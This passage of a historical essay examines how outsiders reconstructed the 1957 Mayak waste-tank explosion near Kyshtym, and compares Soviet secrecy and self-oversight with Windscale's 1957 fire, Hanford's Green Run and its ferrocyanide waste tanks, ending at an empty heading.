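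| March 1959 | Winter 1957 | An accident at a plant at Kasli, near Kyshtym, and closed food shops in Kamensk-Uralsky |
| August 1959 | Before June 1959 | Contaminated soil and the resettlement of several places |
| February 1961 | March 1958 | An explosion that wrecked part of a nuclear plant near Kyshtym |
| December 1961 | May 1961 | A huge explosion, red dust on the trees, and hospital patients with peeling skin |

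The first report came from Soviet employees and visitors at the Brussels world fair, who independently told the same story. The second describes how shops in Kamensk-Uralsky stopped selling milk and meat until new supplies arrived two days later by train and truck. A few leading citizens angered everyone else by wearing small radiation counters. The account is believable because the city lay in the path of the cloud.

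The informant in the February 1961 report, who had lived in Chelyabinsk, described health officials checking peasants' food at the market entrance, and villages burned down after their residents had left with only the clothes they wore. He had also heard that the Techa was highly radioactive by 1954. But he did not know whether the explosion was nuclear or chemical, and none of the five reports dates the explosion to September 1957. An analyst with only these reports could have concluded that something serious had happened near Kyshtym, but not what it was.

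### Medvedev's article and the officials who dismissed it

Zhores Medvedev, who wrote *Stalin and the Atomic Gulag*, was a Soviet biologist whom the authorities had stripped of his citizenship while he was visiting Britain. In *Two decades of dissidence*, a *New Scientist* article about how Soviet scientists had come to oppose their government, Medvedev (1976) mentioned the accident only in passing. He wrote that buried nuclear waste had erupted like a volcano in 1958, killing hundreds of people and contaminating a large area.

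The reaction surprised Medvedev. According to The New York Review of Books, officials in the British nuclear industry questioned whether any such accident had happened, which led him to write *Nuclear Disaster in the Urals*, published in 1979.

He had also made a mistake that misled people who tried to check his story. According to a US government memorandum of February 1977, he had placed the waste near the town of Blagoveshchensk, across the Urals and about 300 kilometres west of Mayak. In December 1976 the CIA's imagery analysts had looked for a burial ground near that town, found none and closed the project. Medvedev's second article, in June 1977, moved the accident to the Kyshtym area and dated it to the winter of 1957–58, according to a summary by smothpubs (2013), a blog about magazines.

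Support came from Lev Tumerman, a Soviet scientist who had emigrated to Israel in 1972. He had driven between Chelyabinsk and Sverdlovsk in 1960, according to Soran and Stillman, though *Analysis of the 1957-58 Soviet Nuclear Accident* (Trabalka, Eyman and Auerbach, 1979) gives the year as 1961. About 100 kilometres from Sverdlovsk, a sign told drivers not to stop for the next 20 or 30 kilometres and to go as fast as they could. He saw no villages, herds or tilled fields, only the chimneys of destroyed houses.

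Tumerman told Soran and Stillman that he had seen the empty land himself, but had only heard from local people that an explosion at a military nuclear plant had caused it. None of the locals knew what kind of explosion it was. His testimony was therefore strong evidence that a large area had been evacuated, but only weak evidence about the cause.

American energy officials accepted that there had been an accident, but not that waste had exploded. In January 1978 Dale Myers, an under secretary at the Department of Energy, wrote to Congressman Morris Udall that the department had been "unable to conceive of a credible accident" caused by exploding waste. Myers admitted he had no concrete information about Soviet waste practices in the 1950s and assumed they were generally similar to American ones.

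That assumption was the weak point in the officials' argument. W. Stratton and colleagues made the same assumption in a 1979 critique in *Science*, quoted in Understanding Society's *Soviet nuclear disasters*. They argued that the heat from a given amount of waste is precisely known, so engineers would design a reliable way to remove it. The heat was predictable, but Mayak had left a tank without adequate cooling for months.

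Asking Soviet officials did not help. When an American delegation on nuclear safety showed its hosts a *New York Times* article about the accident, the hosts said they knew nothing about it and that their agencies dealt only with civilian power stations. They may have been telling the truth, because Minsredmash kept Mayak's affairs from other parts of the Soviet state, and the officials whom foreigners could meet were unlikely to know much.

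### How Medvedev read the research papers

Medvedev assumed that Soviet biologists would have studied such a large contaminated area. The authorities let the biologists publish if they called the contamination "experimental" and left out the location. According to a press article in the CIA's files, Medvedev searched the journals for such papers and looked for omissions and anomalies. For example, a paper might describe an experiment much too big for anyone to have set up on purpose.

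He also spoke about his theory at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government laboratory in Tennessee, where a group of ecologists repeated his search. One of them, Stanley Auerbach, explained their reasoning to the NRC in May 1979. The transcript, published as the NRC's *Another Perspective of the 1958 Soviet Nuclear Accident* (1979), shows how much the group could extract from at least 115 journal articles published over ten years.

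The contaminated area appears to have been large. One set of papers reported on 21 contaminated deer. Deer range widely, and the scientists had presumably shot only some of those living there. If they shot one in ten and the forest held one or two deer per square kilometre (both figures are illustrative), the contaminated area would be 100–200 square kilometres. The papers also described three contaminated bodies of water, the largest of which covered about 20 square kilometres, too big for any biologist to have contaminated for an experiment.

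The strontium-90 density in the papers was as high as 3.4 millicuries per square metre, or 3,400 Ci/km². Auerbach thought that at least 25 square kilometres had 1,000 Ci/km² or more, and the group later widened this to 25–100 square kilometres. Multiplying the two gives a minimum for the strontium on the ground:

25 to 100 km² × 1,000 Ci/km² = 25,000 to 100,000 curies

Mayak's specialists later put the strontium-90 that the wind carried off the site at 54,000 curies, near the middle of this range.

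The papers did not name the site, but they did name its trees, animals and soils. Auerbach's group compared these with Soviet work on where species live and found only one region that had all of them, around the lakes of Chelyabinsk province. One paper also named the province, apparently by oversight.

**Age of the waste.** Cerium-144 loses half its activity in 285 days, while strontium-90 takes about 29 years. Fission produces similar numbers of both atoms, so at first cerium is about 35 times as active. After *t* days, ignoring the slow decay of strontium, the ratio is roughly:

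cerium-144 / strontium-90 = 35 × 0.5^(t/285)

This gives a ratio of 14 after one year and 6 after two. One of the early lake studies had begun when cerium still dominated, and Auerbach concluded that the waste had been one to two years old when it escaped. Mayak's specialists later published the contents of tank 14, which give a ratio of about 12, or an age of about 14 months. This fits the plant's practice of keeping the solution in the tanks for about a year.

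A bomb or a burning reactor should leave comparable amounts of strontium-90 and caesium-137, but in the Soviet studies of land, strontium was more than 100 times as active as caesium. Someone must have removed the caesium first, deliberately or by heating the material, which pointed to a chemical plant that processed spent fuel. The published contents of tank 14 give a strontium-to-caesium ratio of only about 15, but the conclusion about the plant was right.

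Outsiders were least exact about the date. Auerbach estimated that 9–12 years had passed between the contamination and the land studies, which began to appear in the mid-1960s. That points to the middle or second half of the 1950s. The winter of 1957–58 fitted both the papers and the emigrants' stories, but it was a few months after the actual accident.

The method could also produce large errors. According to Auerbach, Medvedev estimated that one lake held a billion curies of strontium-90. He assumed that the lake had no outlet and that the strontium from all the surrounding land had drained into it. Auerbach replied that the lake did have an outlet and that strontium in soil would not move so far in ten years. A billion curies was more than all the strontium in the waste tanks at Hanford. At 3.3 curies per gram of plutonium made, producing that much strontium would also have meant making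 about 300 tonnes of plutonium, thousands of times Mayak's output in its first years.

Auerbach's own estimate for the lake, 100,000 to a million curies, was still more than the explosion spread over the whole Trace. He suggested this might be because the plant had been putting waste in the lake for years. In that case, the lake was a poor guide to the size of the explosion.

Outsiders could not determine from the journals how many people had died, either. An American study, *Search of the Russian scientific literature*, examined Soviet medical papers, underground writings and interviews and found no sign of mass irradiation, only the usual radiation overdoses from work and therapy. Doctors could not pass off the exposure of a thousand villagers as an experiment, as ecologists could with the contamination of a lake.

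### Oak Ridge against Los Alamos

The Oak Ridge group published its full analysis in *Science* in July 1980. Trabalka, Eyman and Auerbach (1980), in *Analysis of the 1957-1958 Soviet Nuclear Accident*, estimated that the contaminated zone held 100,000 to 1 million curies of strontium-90. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *USSR nuclear accident 'confirmed'*, they thought the most likely cause was a chemical explosion of high-level waste from a military plutonium plant. They also asked Soviet scientists to share what they had learned from the clean-up, since no other country had dealt with contamination on that scale.

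Diane Soran and Danny Stillman, of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, came to the opposite conclusion eighteen months later. They agreed that an area near Kyshtym was contaminated but thought that years of careless operation had caused it. They reasoned mostly by analogy with Hanford, because Soviet engineers had probably copied its published technology.

Their explanation had three parts. Leaking reactor fuel had contaminated the cooling water, which ran into the Techa, a river with a tiny fraction of the Columbia's flow at Hanford. Acid smoke from a 150-metre chimney had killed plants for 15–20 kilometres around, leaving the "dead" land that Tumerman saw. Finally, the plant had perhaps put liquid waste into an open lake, where the waste dried out and the wind spread the dust. The burned houses had been the homes of people the authorities had moved away from the river.

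Soran and Stillman accepted that the dried waste might have exploded if it contained ammonium nitrate and a flammable solvent. This put them closer to Medvedev than their conclusion suggests, though they rejected the idea of a single disaster that had killed hundreds and contaminated thousands of square miles.

| | Medvedev | Trabalka and colleagues | Soran and Stillman | Disclosed later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
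| Place | Blagoveshchensk, then Kyshtym | Within 50 km of Kasli | Techa valley, near Kyshtym | Mayak and land to the north-east |
| Date | 1958, then winter 1957–58 | Winter 1957–58 | Gradual, from the late 1940s | 29 September 1957 |
| Main cause | Overheating and nuclear reactions in buried waste | Chemical explosion of high-level waste | Careless disposal of water, smoke and waste | Chemical explosion in a waste tank |
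| Strontium-90 | A billion curies in one lake | 100,000 to 1 million curies | No estimate | 540,000 curies, of which 54,000 left the site |
| Area | Over 2,600 km² | Possibly over 1,000 km² | No total | 1,000 km² above 2 Ci/km²; 23,000 km² above 0.1 |

The Oak Ridge group did best. It identified the cause correctly nine years before the Soviet admission, and the true amount of strontium falls within its estimated range if the part that stayed on the site is included. Its main error was to underestimate how far slight contamination had spread.

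Medvedev was right that stored waste had exploded, the claim officials found hardest to accept. He was wrong about nuclear reactions and about the lake, and no record supports the claim that hundreds of people died quickly. But he had started with only hearsay, and he found the evidence that others could use to correct his mistakes.

Soran and Stillman were wrong about the main question because they treated other hazards as an alternative to an explosion, when the plant had suffered both. They guessed correctly about the Techa and the villages cleared along it, and the wind did later spread dust from Karachay, an open waste lake.

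The evidence against their theory was already in print. They wrote that strontium and caesium would have collected together in the deepest part of a drying pond, but did not discuss the ratio of the two. Dust from such a pond should have contained plenty of caesium, yet the Soviet papers showed very little. The low caesium level also counts against the suggestion by Stratton and colleagues that the contamination was fallout from bomb tests in the Arctic, more than 1,000 miles away.

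### Did the CIA keep quiet to protect the nuclear industry?

In November 1977 the CIA released 14 documents to Critical Mass, an American group critical of nuclear power that had asked for them under the Freedom of Information Act. Three were press items, and the agency had deleted parts of the other 11. It withheld another 15 completely. The group accused the CIA of keeping the accident secret for nearly 20 years, as NZPA's *C.I.A. accused of hiding news of Soviet N-disaster* reported at the time.

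Rabl goes further, writing that informants and aerial photographs had given the CIA a clear picture of the accident by 1960. He says the agency kept this from the public to protect the young nuclear industry and avoid questions about Hanford. In his view, the agency helped the Soviet Union keep the secret until 1989.

The best evidence for a political motive is *The Kyshtym Nuclear Accident* (1978), a CIA memorandum to the agency's director. A panel of advisers had suggested publishing an unclassified account. The memorandum recommends against it because Americans were arguing intensely about nuclear power and waste storage, and the agency could "get caught in the middle". It adds that the CIA was under little pressure to release anything.

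So by October 1978 the domestic debate was a reason for silence, but the memorandum does not fit the rest of Rabl's claim. The advisers wanted to publish to correct stories they considered greatly exaggerated. The memorandum calls a massive explosion in a waste store "scientifically incredible". An account on that basis would have reassured the public about nuclear waste, so the industry would probably have welcomed it. The officials seem to have been protecting the agency from controversy.

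The memorandum also casts doubt on the "clear picture". If the CIA had understood the accident by 1960, its scientific staff would probably not have dismissed the true cause 18 years later. The released reports give five different dates and no cause, although the 15 withheld documents may have contained more, and some people in the agency may have known more than others.

No known document explains the silence of 1958–1960. In 1977 the agency cited the need to protect intelligence sources and methods, classified information and personal privacy. These reasons are plausible for reports from travellers and emigrants who might have had relatives in the Soviet Union. The agency may also have been concerned for the nuclear industry, but for those years this is only an inference.

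There is a stronger case that the Department of Energy had a stake in the answer. It commissioned the Los Alamos study, and it was responsible for America's own military waste, so it had reason to prefer an explanation that did not involve an exploding waste tank. Soran and Stillman wrote openly that Medvedev's claims bore heavily on waste disposal in the United States. This does not prove that they slanted their conclusion, and Oak Ridge, which belonged to the same department, reached the opposite one.

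Secrecy kept information from the American officials responsible for safety. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission was trying to learn from the Soviet accident without being sure what its own government knew about it. At the 1979 briefing, commissioner John Ahearne asked Auerbach whether he had seen classified intelligence on the accident, and Auerbach replied that this was a very difficult question to address.

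### The admission of June 1989

The first official acknowledgement of the accident came from Boris Nikipelov, the first deputy minister of Minsredmash, at a news conference that the local press covered and the news agency Tass then reported. Deseret News reported that the acknowledgement came during a debate in Chelyabinsk over a new nuclear power station in the southern Urals. Nikipelov was trying to win support for the station, and he argued that the site was well chosen because the station would evaporate water from reservoirs that were still contaminated.

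Nikipelov confirmed that a tank of waste had exploded chemically. He described a trail 105 kilometres long and 8–9 kilometres wide. That is about 900 square kilometres, close to the amount of land the state had treated as contaminated. According to the Los Angeles Times, Tass said the long silence was because the accident had happened at a defence plant.

Other parts of the statement were misleading. Tass reported that the authorities had "urgently evacuated" more than 10,000 people, although most of them had waited at least eight months. It also reported no casualties, but nobody could have established that without tracing the soldiers and prisoners who had been under the cloud.

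Soviet specialists followed with a written account, *Report On a Radiological Accident in the Southern Urals*, prepared in response to international concern. The International Atomic Energy Agency circulated it to member states as INFCIRC/368, so foreign scientists could now compare the official figures with their own.

John Trabalka of the Oak Ridge group attended a conference in Luxembourg in October 1990, as did Medvedev. *Report of Foreign Travel of John R. Trabalka* (Trabalka, 1990) describes more than 50 Soviet scientists who came in separate delegations and no longer shared one official position. But Trabalka found the information disappointing. A formerly secret Soviet report from 1974 implied a much larger release of caesium-137 than the new reports did, and Western measurements of soil collected in 1990 also disagreed with the new figures. Gennady Romanov, who directed the research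 institute set up after the explosion, replied that the recent figures were more accurate.

Trabalka was not convinced, and thought that either the figures for 1957 were wrong or Mayak had released caesium on other occasions without reporting it. He also doubted the claim that the villagers had suffered no significant effects. Farm animals were already dying of radiation sickness when the villagers were evacuated, yet the official human doses were only 5–10 per cent of the animals' doses. Part of that gap is plausible, because the animals grazed on contaminated grass all day, but he could not check how much of it was real without the original measurements.

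### Ruthenium over Europe in 2017

In early October 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a fission product with a half-life of about a year. The amounts there were harmless, but the isotope is normally absent from the air. By 9 November the French radiation safety institute, IRSN, had combined the measurements with wind records and placed the source between the Volga and the Urals.

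In *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium from an undeclared major nuclear release in 2017*, Masson and colleagues (2019) narrowed the origin of the release to the southern Urals and considered Mayak the likely source. They estimated the release at about 250 terabecquerels, roughly a fifth of the ruthenium-106 that the wind carried off the site in 1957.

Masson and colleagues' reasoning resembled the analysis of the Soviet ecology papers. A damaged reactor would have released many other substances, but the cloud was almost pure ruthenium, so it probably came from a plant that processes spent fuel. A trace of ruthenium-103, which has a half-life of only 39 days, showed that the fuel had left its reactor about two years earlier, which is unusually soon for reprocessing. They suggested that the plant might have been trying to make a strong cerium-144 source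 for a neutrino experiment in Italy.

Rosatom, the state corporation that now runs Mayak, denied any accident at its plants. In November the Russian weather service, Roshydromet, published measurements from late September showing a sharp rise in ruthenium-106 at Argayash, a settlement near Mayak. A commission set up by Rosatom then suggested that a satellite might have burned up in the atmosphere, although the IAEA had found no satellite containing ruthenium that came down in that period.

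Outside measurements established within weeks that there had been a release, and roughly where and how large it was, whatever the operator said. Outsiders had needed more than two decades to do this after the 1957 accident. The faster result depended partly on the weather, since the wind carried the cloud west over a dense network of stations, whereas in 1957 it had blown north-east across Siberia.

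The network was much less useful to people living near the source. The measurements that mattered to them came from a Russian state agency, which published them almost two months after the cloud had passed. Foreign scientists had no right to enter Mayak, question its staff or examine its records, so they could not confirm what had gone wrong there. Rosatom has not accepted that the ruthenium came from the plant.

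## Windscale and Hanford compared with Mayak

Britain and the United States also made plutonium for weapons in secret, at Windscale on England's north-west coast and at Hanford in Washington state. The comparison helps to separate three possible causes of what went wrong at Mayak: self-oversight, secrecy and the Soviet system. In the 1940s and 1950s, the operators of Windscale and Hanford largely oversaw their own safety, and both governments withheld important information for 30 years or more. But people near these plants had elected representatives, courts and newspapers, and after 1988 an outside board could examine Hanford's waste tanks.

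### The Windscale fire

The United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority, a state body that made plutonium and carried out nuclear research, operated Windscale. On 10 October 1957, eleven days after the explosion at Mayak, its staff found that one of the two reactors was on fire. They had been carrying out a Wigner release, a routine maintenance operation to remove energy stored in the reactor's graphite. This energy builds up as neutrons knock carbon atoms out of place, and heating the graphite lets the atoms slip back and give off the energy as heat. This time the core became too hot, and uranium in it caught fire.

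The fire released iodine-131, which has a half-life of eight days. Cows that eat contaminated grass pass the iodine into their milk, and it collects in the thyroid glands of people who drink the milk. Davies (2017) reports in *Journal marks 60th anniversary of the first serious nuclear accidents* that the authorities banned milk from an area of 500 square kilometres. The ban was public and came within days, while food limits in the Urals took more than seven months and came without an explanation.

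The British warning was still slow. F. Anderson, a member of parliament, asked why the public had heard nothing for almost 24 hours. According to Hansard (1957), the official record of Parliament, the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, replied that officials had not directly informed the public or the schools because radioactivity in the air and on the ground had never approached a dangerous level. His answer did not mention milk, the one route of exposure that had worried the authorities enough to impose a ban.

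British law gave people near Windscale some protection that people near Mayak lacked. The Authority had to pay for any radiation damage, whether or not it had been negligent, and claims from the fire came to less than £100,000. It also needed permission from the ministers responsible for housing and agriculture to discharge radioactive waste. Those ministers did not run the plant, though the parliamentary debates do not show how strictly they used their power. Mayak's managers had discharged waste into the Techa for two years without a meter at the outfall.

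### The Penney inquiry

On 15 October the Authority appointed a committee, chaired by the weapons scientist William Penney, to investigate its own accident. The other members were the deputy director of the Authority's research centre at Harwell and two professors from its panel of engineering consultants. According to the published record of their *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile*, the committee met at the plant from 17 to 25 October, interviewed 37 people and examined 73 technical exhibits. It reported on 26 October, 16 days after the fire, compared with 12 days for the Soviet ministry's commission.

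Macmillan defended the choice of members by pointing out that none belonged to the Authority's industrial group, which ran Windscale. The committee was therefore independent of the plant but not of the Authority, which owned it. Hansard (1957) records that members of parliament objected at once. George Brown wanted a further inquiry under a scientist less closely involved than Penney in secret work. He argued that people learn so little about such plants that it matters a great deal who investigates them. Anderson reported that people in West Cumberland, the area around the plant, did not have confidence in the committee.

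The government published a White Paper, an official document for Parliament, on 8 November, 29 days after the fire. It contained a "less technical version" of the findings on the cause, which Penney's committee had prepared, and the committee's report on how the Authority had protected workers and the public. It also contained comments on those measures from a separate committee of the Medical Research Council, a state body that funded medical research.

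Macmillan withheld the original report on the cause, which stayed classified until January 1988. Davies quotes Richard Wakeford, the editor of the journal that reprinted the report, as explaining that Britain was negotiating with the United States to resume nuclear cooperation and Macmillan feared that the failings it described could spoil the talks. Cooperation resumed in 1958. If Wakeford is right, the prime minister kept the report secret largely because it was embarrassing. The Soviet minister Slavsky had a similar interest in controlling the findings about Mayak, but he did not have to publish any version of them or answer questions about them in public.

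Macmillan asked Alexander Fleck to chair three further committees on the technical lessons and the Authority's organisation. One member of parliament had suggested an independent panel of scientists for future accidents. Macmillan replied that the real experts were all "in one way or another, employed under the Atomic Energy Authority", so he had chosen someone with general scientific knowledge (Hansard, 1957). In July 1958 the government published the report of Fleck's technical committee, which recommended better instruments and other changes before anyone repeated the operation in the second reactor (Hansard, 1958).

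### A licensing law without the Authority

In 1959 Parliament passed a law that required a licence to build or operate a nuclear reactor. The minister of power could attach safety conditions to a licence or revoke it, and appointed inspectors to enforce the system. This gave Britain an outside check with the power to stop work, but the law exempted the Atomic Energy Authority, the only body that had had a serious reactor accident in Britain until then.

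Lord Mills, the minister of power, explained the exemption in November 1958. Hansard (1958) gives his reasons:

- The Authority's work was mainly experimental, so inspectors would have to follow it day by day.
- The inspectorate would have to be much larger, or it would delay the Authority's work.
- Inspectors would need to be as expert in advanced research as the Authority's own scientists.
- The Authority already had an absolute legal duty to prevent radiation damage, and was improving its safety organisation as Fleck had recommended.

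Instead, the prime minister would direct the Authority to follow the inspectors' codes of practice "so far as practicable" and keep them informed. Hansard (1959) records that Reginald Maudling, who presented the bill in the House of Commons, quoted the Latin question "who will guard the guards?" and thought it "rather pointless" to license the people who knew most about the subject. Government departments were also exempt, because one department did not license another.

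The argument about experiments was weak for Windscale because its reactors existed to produce plutonium. Macmillan had also told the House of Commons that the fire began during routine maintenance, with no special experiment under way. The exemption still covered the reactors because it applied to everything the Authority did.

The argument about expertise was stronger, because Britain had few nuclear engineers outside the Authority. Even the first chief inspector, Major-General S. W. Joslin, had worked for it, according to Hansard (1959). But an inspector can ask to see a calculation, or find out which parts of a reactor have no thermometer, without being able to design one. Fleck lacked specialist knowledge of reactors, but his committee still found that the instruments needed improvement.

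Parliament kept the exemption in the Nuclear Installations Act of 1965. The part titled *Control of certain nuclear installations and operations* required any person "other than the Authority" to hold a licence. Later regulations removed those words. Britain had therefore set up an outside inspectorate within two years of the fire but excluded the plant where the fire happened from its oversight.

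### How the Atomic Energy Commission ran Hanford

The United States put its weapons plants under a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), in 1947. The AEC had both to produce plutonium and to decide how much radioactivity its plants could release. General Electric ran Hanford under contract to the AEC, and the company's Health Instrument Divisions were responsible for radiation safety. These divisions could decide from day to day when workers processed irradiated fuel, which gave them some power to hold up production, but their staff worked for the contractor.

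On paper, American limits for workers were no stricter than Soviet ones. GAO's *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1993), a fact sheet from the audit office of the US Congress, gives the recommended worker limit in 1949 as about 15 rem a year. The Soviet norms of 1954 allowed 15 R, nearly the same dose. The committee of specialists whose advice the AEC followed had also recommended a limit of about 1.5 rem for the public, but did not publish this immediately. Soviet villagers had no general limit until 1960.

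Self-oversight at Hanford brought some improvement. The plant released nearly 685,000 curies of iodine-131 between 1944 and 1947, according to ACHRE, a presidential advisory committee that in the 1990s investigated secret American radiation experiments. The AEC's safety advisers concluded that wartime risks were no longer justified. Hanford stored its fuel longer before dissolving it, so that more iodine decayed, and passed the gases through scrubbers that removed about 90 per cent of the remaining iodine. By 1949 daily emissions had fallen a thousandfold from their wartime peak.

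### The Green Run

On 2–3 December 1949, the AEC and the Air Force deliberately suspended these precautions in an experiment called the Green Run. Hanford's workers dissolved "green" fuel that had cooled for only 16 days instead of 90 or more, and left the scrubbers off. The Soviet Union had just tested its first bomb, and the Air Force wanted to learn how to detect Soviet plutonium plants from the gases they gave off. Mayak was the only such plant at the time.

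The effect on the iodine is easy to estimate. Cutting the cooling time by 74 days prevents a little over nine halvings:

2^(74/8) ≈ 600

The fuel therefore contained about 600 times as much iodine as it would have after 90 days. With the scrubbers off, ten times as much of that iodine escaped, so each tonne of fuel released roughly 6,000 times the usual amount.

The recorded release at Hanford was about 7,800 curies of iodine-131, twice what the planners had predicted, and a recalculation in 1992 put it at about 11,000. The early official estimate for the Windscale fire was about 20,000 curies, only two to three times as much. Hanford's neighbours received no warning and no milk ban. Specialists did not yet know that iodine reached people mainly through milk. This partly excuses the planners, but they knew that the iodine would settle on farmland.

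The weather turned out to be wrong for the test, and the cloud hung over the area for several days. Readings on vegetation reached 400 times the level Hanford considered safe for long-term exposure of livestock. Jack Healy of the Health Instrument Divisions recalled deciding to go ahead without being pressed by anyone. Another official told the GAO that the AEC had not wanted to proceed and that the Air Force had made the decision. In either case, the safety staff did not stop the release, and Healy's division was helping to run the experiment.

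Herbert Parker, Hanford's manager, called the risk to personnel "negligible" but reported that the safety staff would resist another such release. This was an honest internal objection, though it came after the release. The GAO found that no regulation limited such emissions at the time, and it found no record that anyone had estimated the doses to people outside the site.

### Secrecy around Hanford

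The Green Run remained secret for more than 36 years, until 1986, longer than the explosion at Mayak did. According to CDC's *HTDS Guide*, a history by the US public health agency, the Department of Energy began releasing tens of thousands of pages about Hanford in 1986 after public pressure and Freedom of Information Act requests. The main report on the Green Run followed in 1989, and the Air Force still kept several passages classified in 1993.

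Hanford's staff also used deception to measure contamination. In 1946 two security agents took the biologist Karl Herde to local farms and introduced him as "Dr. George Herd of the Department of Agriculture". He pretended to check the animals' health while measuring iodine in their thyroids. In 1954 Parker warned that parts of the Columbia River might have to be closed to fishing. The plant published no figures or warning about the fish for many years, partly to avoid alarming the public and partly because the figures could have revealed how much plutonium it made. Soviet officials had behaved in much the same way on the Techa.

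Outsiders in the United States could test the soil near a weapons plant and publish the results, which nobody living near Mayak could have done. Moore (1992), a campaigner, describes an example in *1957: Fateful Year for the Nuclear Weapons Industry*. It followed a fire in 1969 at Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver that made plutonium parts for bombs. Officials had refused to test the soil, so the chemist Edward Martell and his colleagues tested it themselves and found plutonium. When they presented their results in February 1970, the plant's officials disclosed an earlier fire, in September 1957, as another possible source.

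### Ferrocyanide in Hanford's waste tanks

Hanford's closest parallel to tank 14 also began with a shortage of storage for liquid waste. In the early 1950s the plant needed more room but did not want to build many new tanks. *Resolution of the Hanford Site Ferrocyanide Safety Issue*, by Cash, Meacham and colleagues, describes how workers added sodium ferrocyanide and then nickel sulphate to the waste, which made the radioactive caesium sink to the bottom as a sludge. After seven to ten days they drained the liquid into the ground and filled the space with more waste. Between 1953 and early 1958, they left about 140 tonnes of ferrocyanide in the tanks. Hanford later put the number of tanks at 18.

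Ferrocyanide is stable in water, but it contains carbon and nitrogen that can burn. Hanford's tanks also held nitrates and nitrites, which supply oxygen. Mayak's mixture of acetate and nitrate was dangerous for the same reason. A rapid reaction at Hanford would have required enough ferrocyanide, little water and a temperature above 250 °C.

Tests on imitation waste gave an energy of about 6 megajoules per kilogram of ferrocyanide. The richest sludge was 25.5 per cent ferrocyanide when dry:

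0.255 × 6 ≈ 1.5 megajoules per kilogram of sludge

That is about a third of the energy of TNT, and more than twice what the most reactive laboratory mixture of Mayak's salts released. How violent a reaction is also depends on its speed. In the tests, the reaction moved through the sludge at less than 15 centimetres a minute, which is far slower than a detonation but could still raise the pressure in a tank and force out radioactive dust.

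Officials had long treated the tanks as safe without establishing that they were. *Danger of Explosion at Nuclear Plant Covered Up, Energy Dept. Probe Says* (Lippman, 1990) reported on an investigation by the nuclear safety office of the Department of Energy, which by then ran the weapons plants. The office's director, Peter Blush, found that staff and contractors had known since the 1970s that the tanks could explode, but had not told their superiors or taken proper precautions. A departmental study described the danger in 1984, but the public learned of it only in October 1989, when a Senate committee under John Glenn released the study.

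The contractor, Westinghouse, called Blush's report unbalanced and denied hiding anything. One of its vice-presidents argued that safety reports had for many years described hydrogen build-up, a separate hazard in some tanks, and that it "wasn't a high priority" because it was so well known. That may be true, but nobody had resolved the hazard in that time.

John Ahearne, who in 1979 had asked about American intelligence on the Soviet accident, now chaired a committee that advised the energy secretary on nuclear safety. Its members worried that Hanford's operators seemed unconcerned and that the operators assumed no serious accident would happen because none had. Leo Duffy, the Energy Department's head of waste management, had recently visited Kyshtym and thought Hanford's waste was too cool to explode. He was probably right about the average temperature, but the tanks had too few sensors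 to rule out hot spots.

### The safety board presses for measurements

Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988 to examine safety at the weapons plants. It has five seats for nuclear safety experts, whom the president appoints with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may belong to one party. The board can enter classified sites and make formal recommendations to the energy secretary, who must respond publicly, but it cannot order a plant to stop operating.

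The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board first visited Hanford in December 1989, after its members heard about the tanks at their confirmation hearing. It sent three outside experts there the following March. Its *Recommendation to the Secretary of Energy*, dated 27 March 1990, put the probability of an explosion in the old single-walled tanks as low and falling. The board still asked for a study of the chemistry, continuous monitoring, alarms, and a plan for responding to them, because so little was certain about the tanks' contents. It considered hydrogen in the newer double-walled tanks potentially more serious.

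The energy secretary, James Watkins, accepted the recommendation in May and sent a plan in August. On 11 October, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board rejected that plan as "not adequately responsive" and set out what was missing:

- More temperature sensors, at several places and depths in each tank containing substantial amounts of ferrocyanide.
- Continuous recording, with alarms in a permanently staffed room for high temperatures and for failed sensors.
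- Much faster sampling, because the department proposed to finish analysing two samples from each single-walled tank only in September 1998.
- A definite schedule for research into what could make the waste explode.
- A written plan for a tank that began to overheat, and an emergency plan for people on and off the site.

An alarm for failed sensors would have been useful at Mayak's waste store, where instruments had failed. The board still thought an explosion unlikely, but it also insisted on an emergency plan because the staff could not write one in the hours after an accident.

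Other outsiders had raised concerns before the board did, and some were more alarmed. In July 1990 the board's chairman, John Conway, told Glenn's committee that the risk was low, while Ahearne's committee was warning that the operators were complacent. In October the GAO described a worst-case accident with off-site doses 10 to 100 times the department's 1987 estimate. In November Congress required Hanford to list its most dangerous tanks. The department sent the board a new plan in March 1991 (Department of Energy, 1991). The board made the most detailed demands, but with so much pressure from elsewhere, it is impossible to know how much it would have achieved alone.

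### What the samples showed

Researchers heated simulated waste in the laboratory, and workers took samples from the real tanks. The tests showed that a reaction could spread only if the dry waste contained at least about 15 per cent ferrocyanide, and that 12 per cent water stopped it even in the sludge richest in ferrocyanide. Calculations had suggested it would take more than twice as much water. To leave a margin for error, the specialists classed waste as safe only if it contained less than 8 per cent ferrocyanide when dry.

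About 74 per cent of the ferrocyanide went into 14 tanks where it was never concentrated enough for such a reaction. The other four tanks held the dangerous mixture, but Cash and colleagues report that by the 1990s the ferrocyanide there had fallen to a tenth of its original concentration or less. Heat, radiation and alkali had slowly broken it down into harmless compounds.

The nickel from the original process helped to confirm this, because it does not decay or break down in the tank. A sample with plenty of nickel and almost no cyanide must therefore once have contained ferrocyanide. Without the nickel test, low cyanide might only have meant that workers had drilled in the wrong place. Workers obtained samples from ten of the tanks, although one yielded only a few grams of sludge. The specialists judged the remaining tanks from their records and from similar tanks. One tank had been listed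 by mistake.

The hazard had therefore disappeared by itself before anyone outside the department examined it. Cash and colleagues call it a "perceived problem", and six years of study confirmed the operators' relaxed view of the tanks as they were in 1990, but did not show that this view had been reasonable. Between 1966 and 1976, Hanford's workers had heated waste in three ferrocyanide tanks, to as much as 125 °C, to evaporate its water. The ferrocyanide in those tanks was too dilute to react dangerously, and the heat helped to destroy it. But in 1990 specialists still knew little about what could start a reaction, so the workers who heated the waste could not have been sure that drying it was safe. Mayak's specialists had also trusted that their waste would stay stable, and they were wrong.

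In a March 1996 letter, the Department of Energy (1996) reported that it had finished the work the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board had asked for. The board closed its recommendation on 4 September, and on 2 December the department announced that it intended to close the whole issue. The board agreed that the department's final report adequately showed that the ferrocyanide had broken down.

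### The board in 2025 and 2026

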